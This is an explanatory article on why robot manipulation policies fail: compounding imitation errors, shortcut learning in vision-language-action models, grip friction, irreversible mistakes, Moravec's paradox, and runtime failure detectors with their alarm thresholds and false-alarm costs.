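| The policy corrects it at once | 0.5 | 1 |
| The policy takes ten steps to correct it | about 5 | about 10 |
| The policy never corrects it | 107 | 368 |

If the policy can't recover from a slip, about 61% of the 500-step attempts would still contain no slips. The other 39% would be off course for an average of 271 steps, which is probably enough to ruin most of them. Doubling the length of the task doubles the average number of steps off course across all attempts if the policy can recover, but more than triples it if the policy can't.

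Teaching a robot to recover from mistakes helps only if recovery is possible. Even an expert cook who takes over after an egg yolk breaks can't mend it, so that one mistake greatly worsens the result however well the robot has learned. In tasks like this, the robot has to avoid the first mistake.

### When no movement is exactly right

In Ross and Bagnell's ε, every action counts as either right or wrong, which suits a video game with a few buttons. But a robot arm moves by continuous amounts, so a policy that should move the gripper 10 mm may move it 10.1 mm, and that counts as wrong. Because the policy will almost never match the demonstrator exactly, ε is close to 1 and a limit of εT² is of little use to engineers.

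In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that in some tasks, the error during execution exceeds the error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, T, until it reaches a ceiling. The factor grows at least as fast as 1.05ᵀ, which is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

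A simplified version of the argument starts with a gripper 1 mm off its path. Suppose that, without correction, the deviation grows by 5% at each step and either stays on the same side of the path or switches sides every time. If it stays on the same side, pushing back by 1.05 mm cancels it. If it switches sides, the same push increases it to 2.1 mm, and a policy that keeps correcting this way more than doubles it again at each later step. A demonstrator who never leaves the path doesn't show which case applies, and no policy whose correction is proportional to the deviation can work in both.

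The full result applies even when the system would settle down if the robot left it alone. In that case, the policy's attempts to copy the demonstrator make the system unstable. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one such task, random movements produced smaller errors than any of the policies learned from demonstrations.

The proof assumes that the policy learns only from demonstrations, with no information about how the objects and the arm will respond to its movements. It also assumes that the policy is smooth, meaning that similar situations lead to similar actions, and that it chooses each action from the current situation alone. Any randomness in its actions must be the same in every situation.

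The researchers also constructed the tasks in the proof as worst cases, so the result doesn't mean that errors grow exponentially in most kitchens or warehouses. DYNA's robot folded more than 850 napkins in a day, which would have been very unlikely if errors usually grew that fast.

Engineers can keep a robot's small errors from growing exponentially by using *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several movements at once and carries them out before it uses the cameras again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this works if the system is stable when left alone. The robot doesn't react to its own small deviation during the chunk, so the deviation has time to die out. Fairly short chunks are enough.

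Robot arms often meet the stability condition, because a simple controller keeps pulling the gripper towards each position the policy commands. The objects they handle may not meet it. For example, a bottle that has started to tip will keep tipping while the arm finishes its chunk of planned actions. Longer chunks also delay the robot's response to other changes, such as a cook taking the bowl it is reaching for.

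Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, for some unstable tasks, no learning method can avoid exponential growth in errors using clean demonstrations alone. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues recommend adding small random disturbances to the movements in some demonstrations. The demonstrator then has to keep correcting the disturbances, which gives the policy examples of how to get back on course. The recorded actions must be the ones the demonstrator intended, without the added disturbances, or the policy would learn to copy those too.

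A robot can learn from this kind of noise to recover when its gripper is slightly out of place. The noise is much less likely to help with a torn bag or a carton stuck to the item, because small disturbances near the normal path rarely cause these problems.

### What demonstrations leave out

Demonstrators are usually good at the task, so things rarely go wrong. When a demonstrator does fail, the team has a reason to discard the recording, because a policy that copies everything would copy the failure too. For *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) produced up to 100,000 demonstrations of a simulated arm picking up objects. The demonstrators were programs trained by trial and error, with access to every object's exact position. They succeeded in 85% to 98% of attempts, and the researchers recorded only the successes.

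Keeping the recordings of failures would not have solved the problem by itself. A recording of someone dropping a can demonstrates only the mistake, and the policy also needs examples of someone picking the can up again. The Siemens team recorded recoveries on purpose, but these recordings made up less than 10% of its demonstrations.

Demonstrations also leave out changes of plan, since the instruction normally stays the same from start to finish. Once the arm is well on its way to the stove, for example, its position shows which task the robot is doing. The policy can then predict the next movement without the instruction, so training does little to teach it to keep using the instruction.

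*Heed* (Yardımcı, 2026) tested this by replacing the instruction partway through simulated tasks with another that was possible in the same scene. GR00T N1.7 completed the new task in 96 of 2,160 attempts, and in 44 of those it finished the old task first. π0.5 completed the new task in 18 of 2,160. GR00T was much more likely to switch when the instruction changed early. It did only the new task in 123 of 360 attempts when the change came after a tenth of the usual time for the first task, but in 15 of 360 when it came after a quarter.

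A robot that fails to adapt to a late change would be awkward to work with, since customers and cooks change their minds. The problem appears to be largely a lack of training examples. Yardımcı cites another method, *Wormhole*, which trained π0.5 on demonstrations of switching and raised its success rate after a late change from about 1% to between 85% and 92%.

### Learning the place instead of the object

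Even when the training data include the right movements, a policy may learn to choose them for the wrong reason. If the soup can is always at the back left of the table, "go to the back left" and "find the soup can" fit the demonstrations equally well, so training can't distinguish them. A robot that has learned the first rule will reach for the wrong place once someone moves the can. Chen and colleagues found this kind of *shortcut learning* in π0.5.

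Emukpere and colleagues removed the shortcut gradually. They put five objects on a simulated table and asked the model for one of them, such as a can. At first, each object could appear only within its own small area. They then enlarged the areas and retrained the model for each layout, until every object could appear anywhere on the table. The results below are for SmolVLA, a small VLA.

| Where each object could appear | Grasped the requested object | Grasped any object | Gripper ended within 5 cm of the requested object |
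|---|---|---|---|
| Its own area, 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Its own area, 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Its own area, 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere on a 35 × 50 cm surface | 2% | 12% | 4% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives success rates of 42% and 48% for the two middle layouts, but the overall pattern is the same.)

In the last layout, only about one in six grasps was of the requested object, close to the one in five expected from random choice. Increasing the demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 made no meaningful difference to SmolVLA and improved π0.5 only slightly, to a 6% success rate.

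A second test kept the small areas but changed which objects appeared in which areas. During training, each object appeared in three of the five areas. The researchers then put each object in the other two, so the model had seen every object and every area but not those combinations. Success fell from 44% to zero. The model still grasped an object in 31% of attempts, but never the right one.

This test is especially convincing because the new arrangements were no harder to reach. The first test is less clear because objects spread across a large surface are also harder to locate precisely. Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the models could still grasp but could no longer identify what to grasp. That conclusion fits the second test better than the first, where the arm often closed its gripper on empty table, so those attempts didn't test whether it could still grasp.

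### When the robot does the old task

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which modifies the LIBERO tests, gives some strange examples of the same problem. One model had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the arm grasped at the air where it used to be. The arm also made almost the same movements when the instruction was "xxx".

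Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six VLAs with LIBERO-PRO scenes that kept the objects in place but changed which one the instruction asked for. Three of the models, including SmolVLA, had learned to associate the scene with a movement, so they went to the object from the scene's original task. π0 and π0-FAST, two relatives of π0.5, instead used the instruction to recall where the requested object had been during training, and went there. π0.5 usually did the same.

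In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model given a new instruction still completes the scene's original task. π0.5 completed the new task 13% of the time and the original task 61% of the time. Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed the new task 0.4% of the time and the original task 79% of the time.

The researchers also removed the instructions from the ordinary LIBERO tests. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69% of the time on average and π0.5 52% of the time, because most scenes appear with only one task or a few. On ten tasks that all share one scene, where only the instruction identifies the task, both models fell to about 10%, the score a robot would get by doing the same task every time.

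In a set of scenes containing both the original target and the newly requested object, removing the original target raised average success at the new task from 20% to 40%. An operator could similarly clear away items that a robot often handles before asking for something else, but that would defeat much of the purpose of a general robot.

These models can sometimes still find an object after it moves, as Zhang, Li and colleagues showed by examining how π0.5 processes an instruction. The instruction can affect the arm's movement by two routes. In one, the model uses the object's name to locate it in the camera image, and the part that generates movements uses the result. In the other, the instruction reaches that part directly, without going through the image.

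The researchers moved the requested object and blocked one route at a time, with 200 attempts in each condition. π0.5 closed its gripper on the moved object in 29 attempts with both routes open, in none with the image route blocked, and in 64 with the direct route blocked. The model had therefore located the object at least some of the time, but the direct route often sent the arm to the old place anyway. In familiar scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts. Both routes led to the same place in those scenes, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the conflict.

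Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one raised success with moved objects from 17% to 41% without further training. This wouldn't work for every model. With either route blocked, π0 never grasped the moved object, which suggests that it had lost the ability to locate the object from its name.

### Why unfamiliar scenes still produce smooth movements

In most of the failures that Emukpere and colleagues observed, the robot's arm made "smooth and confident" grasping motions towards seemingly arbitrary places. A person who couldn't find an object would hesitate or ask where it was.

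A policy network turns any camera image into a movement. It can't signal that none of its movements is suitable unless engineers add a way to do so. Training doesn't teach it to stop either, because every image in a typical set of demonstrations is paired with a movement to copy.

The way some models generate movements probably makes the problem harder to see. π0.5 starts with random numbers and adjusts them in several steps until they form a movement like those in its training data. Demonstrators usually move smoothly, so the result tends to look smooth even when it doesn't suit the scene. Engineers therefore need separate methods to estimate how uncertain the policy is.

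Engineers can train a robot to stop in particular cases. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Leap-VLA*, found that their policy kept moving objects when the instruction didn't fit the scene. They made counterexamples by reusing recorded scenes and pairing them with instructions from other sets of tasks, then trained a check that halts the arm when the two don't match. The check stopped the robot in those cases without reducing success on possible tasks. However, the counterexamples covered only mismatched instructions, so the check may not respond to a leaking bottle or a damaged gripper.

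### Choosing the right object and handling it

A robot can also choose the right object and still fail to pick it up or put it where it belongs. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured these problems separately using INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks. They recorded whether the gripper came close to the right object at any point (which they call "intention"), whether it grasped the object, and whether the robot completed the task. The table shows results for π0 after fine-tuning.

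| Kind of task | Came close to the right object | Grasped it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 99% | 78% | 48% |
| Unfamiliar object to pick up | 94% | 64% | 49% |
| Unfamiliar object to put it on | 100% | 66% | 24% |
| Extra objects in the scene | 83% | 61% | 25% |
| Indirect description of the object | 90% | 45% | 26% |
| Indirect description and extra objects | 39% | 17% | 11% |

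In most rows, the robot usually approached the right object but completed the task less than half the time. This was true even of the original tasks, so unfamiliar conditions explain only part of the gap. When asked to put something on an unfamiliar object, such as a keyboard, the robot chose what to pick up as well as before but succeeded about half as often. The comparison is approximate because the rows involve different combinations of objects.

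Training on reworded instructions gives clearer evidence that the two abilities can improve separately. When the researchers changed the verbs in the instructions, the fine-tuned π0 approached the right object less often. After fine-tuning with varied wording, it approached the right object 98.6% of the time with either wording, but its success rate still fell by 11.5 percentage points when the wording changed.

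The measure of intention is generous, however, because the gripper only has to pass near the right object once, and the original scenes contain only the object to move and its destination. A robot that always headed for the nearest thing it could pick up might score well. The last row of the table shows results for harder choices. In one task, the instruction asked for a rabbit's favourite vegetable, meaning a carrot, and a toy rabbit stood nearby. The robot coped fairly well with either the description or the toy alone, but with both present it tried to move the wrong object much more often.

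Emukpere and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern: choosing the object was a bigger problem than grasping it. The difference may come from training, since the INT-ACT models had learned from large, varied collections of robot data, while SmolVLA had practised on five objects that mostly stayed in their own areas. Tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues also suggest that choosing where to reach is the main difficulty when objects move. Their adjusted version of π0.5 first closed its gripper on the right object in 53% of attempts and completed the task in 41%, so it failed far more often before the first grasp than after it.

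An engineer needs to know which problem a robot has, because the remedies differ. Demonstrations with objects in many places could stop a robot from going to the wrong shelf, but they might not help much if the robot finds the right bottle and then drops it.

The two problems can also affect each other. In INT-ACT, changing only where the robot had to put an object altered the rate of successful grasps by up to 40 percentage points. In a VLA, the same network handles the instruction, the image and the movement, so a new destination can disturb a grasp that used to work.

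## Why is handling objects so unforgiving?

A robot can choose the right jar, reach it accurately and still drop it. Friction holds the jar still in the gripper as long as it stays above a threshold, but the jar slides out if friction is even slightly too low.

### When a grip holds

Suppose two fingers hold a jar from opposite sides, and each presses with a force N. Friction lets each finger support a weight of up to μN. The number μ is the *coefficient of friction*, which depends on both surfaces and is lower when they are slippery. The jar stays in place if

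2μN ≥ mg,

where m is its mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². Researchers apply the same simple model to human hands, as in *Assessment of Hand Function Through the Coordination of Contact Forces*.

The table applies the condition to a 500 g jar, using illustrative values of μ. The gripper presses with 4.1 newtons, a third more than it needs to hold a dry jar. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same safety margin in *Synchronized Online Friction Estimation and Adaptive Grasp Control for Robust Gentle Grasp*.

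| | Dry jar | Wet jar |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of friction, μ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Minimum force from each finger | 3.1 N | 12.3 N |
| Heaviest jar that a 4.1 N grip can hold | 670 g | 170 g |

With this grip, the coefficient of friction, μ, could fall from 0.8 to 0.6 without any visible effect, but below 0.6 the jar would start to slide. The wet jar would slide two centimetres in less than a tenth of a second. A policy that processed camera images twice a second might not detect the slip until the jar was near the floor.

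Movement also reduces the margin. Lifting the jar at 3 m/s², the highest acceleration in Niu and colleagues' tests, requires 31% more grip force than holding it still.

A grip firm enough to hold a wet jar could crush a paper cup, so a robot can't just squeeze everything harder. In *Hybrid Gripper Finger Enabling In-Grasp Friction Modulation Using Inflatable Silicone Pockets*, Ly, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead built a finger that becomes less slippery when its silicone pocket inflates.

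The best surface for a finger also depends on whether the object is wet or dry. Qatmeera, Bajjaly and Kasem (2024), in *Frictional Properties of Biomimetic Micro-Hexagonal-Textured Surfaces Interacting with Soft Counterfaces*, compared a smooth rubbery pad with one that had tiny hexagons like those on a tree frog's toes. The smooth pad gripped better when dry. On wet glass, the textured pad had up to 13 times as much friction at the moment sliding began.

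People use touch to adjust their grip. In *Control of Precision Grip Force in Lifting and Holding of Low-Mass Objects*, people held a 200 g object with an average of 2.68 N when its surface was slippery rayon and 1.37 N when it was sandpaper. Niu and colleagues' gripper similarly uses touch sensors to estimate friction and continuously adjust its force. They tested it on a moistened plastic cup while adding water. When objects differ greatly in weight, someone still has to adjust the force at which the gripper registers contact, so the robot needs some information about an object before touching it.

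Small position errors can have equally abrupt effects. If a finger comes down a millimetre too far inwards, it may land on the jar's rim instead of passing beside it.

### What a camera can't see

A full milk carton and a nearly empty one can look identical. A policy that relies only on the current image has to lift both the same way, so it may let the full one slip or jerk the lighter one upwards. To tell them apart, it needs a force sensor or a memory of how the arm moved at the start of the lift.

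Other important properties are hidden too. Spilled honey may have stuck a jar to the shelf, or a bag may be supporting the rest of a pile. The robot may find this out only when it pulls on the jar or the bag.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose company makes warehouse robots, thinks robots can't learn human-like dexterity from video alone. His essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she took about four times as long, although she could still see the matches and sense forces elsewhere in her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure. Brooks argues that engineers have long known how to record sound and images but have no comparable technology for touch, so demonstrations leave out most of what the hand feels.

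His case is weaker now that Physical Intelligence's robots have completed 11 of Benjie Holson's 15 household challenges without force sensors. Holson told Scientific American that he had expected robots to need them to spread peanut butter and insert a key. Instead, a camera near the fingers shows how far the rubber fingertips, the knife or the bread bends, so the robot's control policy can infer the force.

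This method works only when a force has a visible effect. A thin film of water on a bottle may not change how the fingertips bend until the bottle starts to slip. The robots could do these tasks without touch, but they succeeded only about half the time on average, which doesn't establish that cameras are enough for reliable work.

### Objects that change shape

Six numbers are enough to describe where a rigid box is, three for its position and three for its orientation, but a crumpled towel or a half-full bag can't be described so briefly. Towels and bags also change shape when the robot touches them, so the image it used to plan a grasp is soon out of date.

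Connectors on flexible cables are harder to insert than rigid ones because the cable can twist and sag. Rivière and Denain report that one robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, though it took 27 seconds for each. But the battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots insert flexible-cable connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. If that is accurate, robots can manage flexible materials when the job stays much the same. A robot connecting cables inside a cramped computer case would also have to route them through narrow gaps that it can't see well.

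### Mistakes that a robot can't undo

Robots can gain only so much from retrying because they can't undo some mistakes, such as dropping and breaking a jar. A language model, by contrast, can redraft a bad sentence before anyone reads it.

Suppose each attempt has probability s of succeeding and probability d of ending in a failure that the robot can't fix. After any other failure, the robot tries again under the same conditions. With unlimited retries, its chance of eventually succeeding is s/(s + d). If s is 90% and d is 1%, that chance is only 98.9%. To raise it to 99.9%, the robot would have to reduce d to 0.09%, or about one attempt in 1,100.

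Amazon's stowing robot has a success rate of 85.9% and a defect rate of 4.8%. At those rates, retrying would raise the overall success rate to only about 94.7%, so preventing drops and damage would matter more than adding retries.

A deadline can make even a harmless mistake permanent, as with the egg in the hot pan. A missed package may move out of reach on the conveyor. Moving slowly can make contact gentler, but it leaves less time for another try. Stopping isn't always safe, such as when the robot is holding a pan of hot oil.

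### Why navigation and driving are different

Navigation is more forgiving than handling objects. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 cm off course when crossing a room, but not when grasping a glass. For example, a robot 60 cm wide has 15 cm to spare on each side of a 90 cm doorway. A gripper that opens to 85 mm has only 5 mm to spare on each side of a 75 mm jar. The navigating robot also has no contact forces to control, and what it learns in simulation transfers more reliably to the real world.

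Self-driving cars show how long it can take to deal with rare events, even for machines that don't have to touch anything on purpose. Holson notes that Waymo was driving on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers.

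A robot has to touch an unfamiliar object to pick it up, so it must predict how the object will bend, slip or break. A car mainly has to predict where an object will go, and it can often respond to an unfamiliar one by slowing down and keeping its distance, without having to identify it.

Driving is harder in another way, because one mistake at speed can kill someone. A picking robot behind a fence can drop a few products a day and still be useful, so companies can deploy it at a lower level of reliability. The 15 years between Waymo's first drives and Holson's ride are therefore a poor guide to how long warehouse robots will take. They may be more relevant to home robots, which work near people. Holson now expects home robots to take at least six years, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15.

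### When the robot's own body changes

A policy learns how a particular arm responds to its commands, but that response can change as the arm wears or breaks. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (Jo, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated such faults in a seven-joint arm by locking one joint or increasing its friction, then tested π0.5 on the LIBERO tasks. The policy's success rate was 96.6% with a healthy arm.

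| Faulty joint, counting from the base | Joint locked | Friction increased 300-fold |
|---|---|---|
| First | 57.4% | 60.5% |
| Second | 0% | 34.0% |
| Third | 37.5% | 44.0% |
| Fourth | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Fifth | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Sixth | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Seventh | 66.7% | 67.7% |
| Average | 48.4% | 55.1% |

Some of these failures were unavoidable, because the second joint mainly controls vertical movement and locking it makes many tasks impossible. Jo and colleagues argue that the friction results show a weakness in the policy, since a stiff joint can still reach every position. But for six of the seven joints, adding friction gave results close to those for locking the joint. The friction may have been so extreme that the joints could barely move, so the test is weaker evidence about ordinary wear.

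Another test gives better evidence that the policy itself has difficulty. The researchers locked a joint for the first part of a task, then released it. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy completed the task, even though the arm worked normally after the release. The fault had moved the arm into situations the policy had not been trained on, and errors compound in such situations.

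The researchers then added a small network that infers the fault from the arm's recent movements and corrects the policy's commands. It raised the average from 48.4% to 55.2% with a locked joint and from 55.1% to 59.2% with high friction, although locked joints were the only fault in its training. On a real arm of a different type, π0.5 failed every attempt to move a bowl when either of two joints was locked, but succeeded in most attempts with the correction. To train the network, however, the researchers needed recordings of a healthy arm doing the same task.

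Other policies seem to adapt without such an addition. Rivière and Denain report that Skild AI's model adjusted to jammed motors, missing limbs and unexpected loads while the robot was running, and that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 kept working when people physically disturbed the robot. They give no success rates for either model, so these results don't show how often the adaptation works.

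Training may explain much of the difference. Skild trains its model in simulation on many kinds of robot body, so a robot with a damaged limb may resemble one the model has already controlled. The task also matters, because a walking robot can limp and still reach its destination, but a gripper that is a centimetre off may miss the jar.

### Does Moravec's paradox explain the difficulty?

*Moravec's paradox* is the claim that tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, and the reverse. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but could barely match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) noted that computers could already play chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that found and moved the pieces was complex and unreliable.

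His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so their brains have become very good at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are not especially good at it and machines can catch up more easily.

Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the claim on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Only the tasks that fit the paradox remain, so it describes what researchers have chosen to study. He also argues that the paradox can't be used to predict breakthroughs. Recognising objects in images was a standard example of a task that was hard for machines until performance rose sharply around 2012.

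The paradox has had some predictive success, however. Erdil (2024) used it in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* to forecast that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and science before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. AI has since advanced much further in mathematics and software than robots have in manual trades. But language models were already improving quickly in 2024, so someone could have made the same forecast from recent trends without a theory about evolution.

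Moravec's timetable was much less accurate. He expected robots to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients between about 2000 and 2010. In February 2026, cooking simple meals was still at an early research stage.

The paradox is also too broad to explain why robots do some manual tasks much better than others. Most people find it easy to fold a napkin, unload a box and pick up a wet bottle. Commercial robots fold napkins and unload boxes reliably, but wet bottles contributed to the failure of a shop robot. Friction, hidden properties and the consequences of a mistake explain that difference better than how old the human skills are, and engineers can measure or change all three.

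## Can a robot tell that something is wrong?

A robot arm that misses an object may still go through the motions of putting it down, with nothing in its gripper. *SAFE* (2025) shows two vision-language-action models (VLAs) doing this in simulation. A policy normally has no way to report such a problem, so engineers can add a *runtime monitor*, a separate program that tracks the attempt and raises an alarm.

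### Unfamiliar, failing or finished?

A monitor can check whether the scene is unfamiliar, whether the current attempt is failing, or whether the task is complete. The answers often differ. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained a two-armed robot to clean up spills with white and grey towels, then gave it a green one. The robot usually failed but sometimes cleaned up the spill. An alarm for every unfamiliar towel would have interrupted the successful attempts.

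Robots also fail in familiar scenes. One of Xu and colleagues' simulated robots had to put a square onto a peg, and it sometimes failed even when nothing about the scene had changed. Its errors included dropping the square and leaving it tilted on the peg. A monitor that detects only unfamiliar scenes may not react until the square has fallen, because the scene looks normal until then.

Checking whether a task is complete requires a clear definition of success. In the Siemens trial, a bag could be inside its box and still prevent the box from closing flat. A monitor that checked only whether the bag had left the gripper would have counted this as a success.

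### How detectors find trouble

One approach is to measure how different the current scene is from the training data. Most detectors compare the policy's internal summaries of images rather than the raw images, because a shadow can change many pixels without affecting the task. In *random network distillation*, for example, engineers train one network to copy the outputs of another, randomly generated network on scenes from successful runs. The copy is accurate on similar scenes but not on different ones, so a larger error indicates a less familiar scene.

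Judging a scene only by its distance from familiar ones can cause many false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that groups familiar scenes into clusters and measures how far the current scene is from the nearest cluster. Only 24% of successful runs finished without an alarm.

Another approach is to generate several possible movements from the robot's policy and check whether they agree. The movements may differ even when nothing is wrong, because a robot can have two good ways around an obstacle, so Römer and colleagues measure whether they fall into a few clear groups or are scattered. An older method, STAC, compares each new plan with the previous one where they overlap in time. Xu and colleagues found that STAC took 1.45 seconds per step to generate the 256 plans it needed, compared with about 0.04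 seconds for their own method. Checking for agreement may also miss a robot that confidently repeats the wrong task, since its plans could all agree.

Engineers can also train a detector on the policy's internal activity. *SAFE* found that this activity looked similar in failed attempts at different tasks. The paper describes a small network that was trained on successful and failed runs to recognise this pattern, then tested on tasks that were not in its training data. The network adds less than a millisecond to each step.

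The table compares three detectors from 2025. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that don't. Random guessing scores 50%.

| | FAIL-Detect (Xu and colleagues) | SAFE | FIPER (Römer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal | Unfamiliar scene | Internal activity typical of failure | Unfamiliar scene and scattered movements together |
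| Runs needed | Successes only | Successes and failures | Successes only |
| Result | Balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots | Scored a failed run above a successful one 78% of the time on new simulated tasks | Balanced accuracy of 78%; caught 91% of failures, with false alarms in 35% of successes |
| Warning time | On average, before a successful run would have ended | Often early in the run, but sometimes after an object had slipped | After 30% of the maximum run length, on average |

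The researchers used different tasks and measures, so the table can't show which detector is best. FAIL-Detect's figures are somewhat high because they average the best version's results from each test, and an engineer wouldn't know in advance which version that would be. Römer and colleagues chose some of FIPER's settings based on how well they worked on the same five tasks used to test it.

FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its signals are high. When Römer and colleagues let either signal trigger the alarm, FIPER caught practically every failure but also raised an alarm in 95% of successful runs.

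Some detectors may do well only because failed runs last longer. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors in simulations where every failure lasted until the time limit. A score that only counted elapsed time therefore separated failures from successes perfectly, though it could not have given early warning. Another monitor, which checked whether the gripper had stopped moving, scored failures above successes 98% of the time over whole runs but only 64% of the time over just the early part. One version of SAFE adds up its scores as the run goes on, so its results may also partly reflect run length.

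Later detectors build on the same ideas. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines distance from the training data with agreement between successive plans, and needs no examples of failure. *FailureSpot* (2026) tries to identify when a failure begins, and *SAFECAST* (2026) adapts SAFE's approach to changed conditions.

### Setting the alarm threshold

These detectors produce a score, and engineers have to decide how high it can go before it triggers an alarm. *Conformal prediction* is a way to set this threshold from past runs. Suppose the engineers have 99 successful runs and want false alarms in no more than 5% of future successes. They take the highest score from each run, sort the 99 values, and use the 95th smallest as the threshold.

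This works because of how the next successful run ranks among the others. If all 100 runs took place under comparable conditions, the new run's highest score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions. It exceeds the threshold only if it is in one of the top five, which has a 5% chance. More generally, with n successful runs and a false-alarm target of α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

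k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The calculation works whatever the score measures and however the scores are distributed, but it needs enough runs. Römer and colleagues had ten successful runs for each real-robot task. Even with the alarm threshold set at the highest of those ten scores, the guaranteed limit on the false-alarm rate is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Guaranteeing a limit of 5% takes at least 19 runs.

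The 5% limit is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers might have collected. With a particular set, the true false-alarm rate could easily be as low as about 2% or as high as about 10%.

Scores often rise and fall during a normal run, so many detectors use a threshold that changes over time. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a version whose guarantee on false alarms covers the whole run, however many times the detector checks. The FIPER results in the table come from a simpler changing threshold without this guarantee. With a guaranteed threshold, FIPER caught 72% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs. The false alarm rate was above the targets of 1% to 10%, probably in part because the tests included altered scenes, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

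The guarantee doesn't limit missed failures either, since a detector that never raised an alarm would meet any false-alarm target. Engineers need examples of failures to estimate how many a detector misses, but the next failure may not resemble those examples.

The bigger problem for unusual events is that the past runs must be comparable with the new one. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states that the guarantee applies only to successful in-distribution runs. In tests on real robots, Xu and colleagues set thresholds using ordinary runs, then crumpled the towel or changed its colour. Most of their detectors became less accurate, and some raised alarms in nearly every successful run.

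Many of those successes were slow or jerky, so the alarms were partly reasonable. Xu and colleagues got better results by setting new thresholds from successful runs in the altered scenes. But no such runs exist when a robot first encounters a crumpled towel, and the engineers may not know they need to collect any.

### Why most alarms can be false

When failures are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it meets its false-alarm target. If 1% of attempts fail, and a detector catches 90% of failures but also raises alarms in 5% of successes, about 85% of its alarms will be false.

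| In 10,000 attempts | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 failures | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 successes | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are right. At 600 picks an hour, the picking cell would have about 35 alarms an hour, about 30 of them false. If a person had to respond to each alarm, the monitor would cause far more interventions than the failures would.

When a robot fails less often, a larger share of the detector's alarms are false. If only 0.1% of attempts fail, less than 2% of the same detector's alarms are correct. For half the alarms to be correct at a 1% failure rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

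The harm from a false alarm depends on what the robot does next. Pausing for a second look may take very little time, but abandoning a good attempt wastes all the work so far. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the time lost by stopping and starting again in simulated tasks, assuming that each reset counts as ten times the duration of a typical successful attempt.

With the policy OpenVLA-OFT, the monitor that checks for movement caught 88% of failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Each correct alarm therefore saved 87 steps, which cost about 0.09 times as much as a reset. A false alarm cost about 1.24 times as much as a reset, because the robot had to reset and repeat an attempt that would have succeeded. One false alarm cancelled the savings from about 14 correct ones. Since about 14% of attempts failed, the monitor could save money only if its false-alarm rate stayed below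 about 1%. The rate was 7.25%, although the researchers had aimed for 5%.

Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would have to keep its false-alarm rate to about 3% or less. The researchers again aimed for 5% with a SAFE-style detector, but it raised false alarms in 26.5% of successful attempts at tasks excluded from its training.

With OpenVLA-OFT, the monitor that checks for movement still lost money when the researchers made a reset much cheaper relative to the robot's time. But none of the simulated failures broke anything. Stopping a robot before it smashes a bottle would save much more than 87 steps, so false alarms would be easier to justify. Monitors are also more useful for unreliable robots. The SAFE-style detector reduced costs in three of six tests with policies the researchers had deliberately weakened, and it saved the most where 34% of attempts failed.

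### Can a vision-language model watch the robot?

A *vision-language model* can answer questions about images or video, such as "Is the lid on the jar?" It could in principle recognise problems that nobody had anticipated and explain them in words. But large models are slow to run, and Römer and colleagues argue that monitors based on them raise an alarm only after an error has become visible. That makes them better suited to checking a finished task than to detecting a bottle as it starts to slip.

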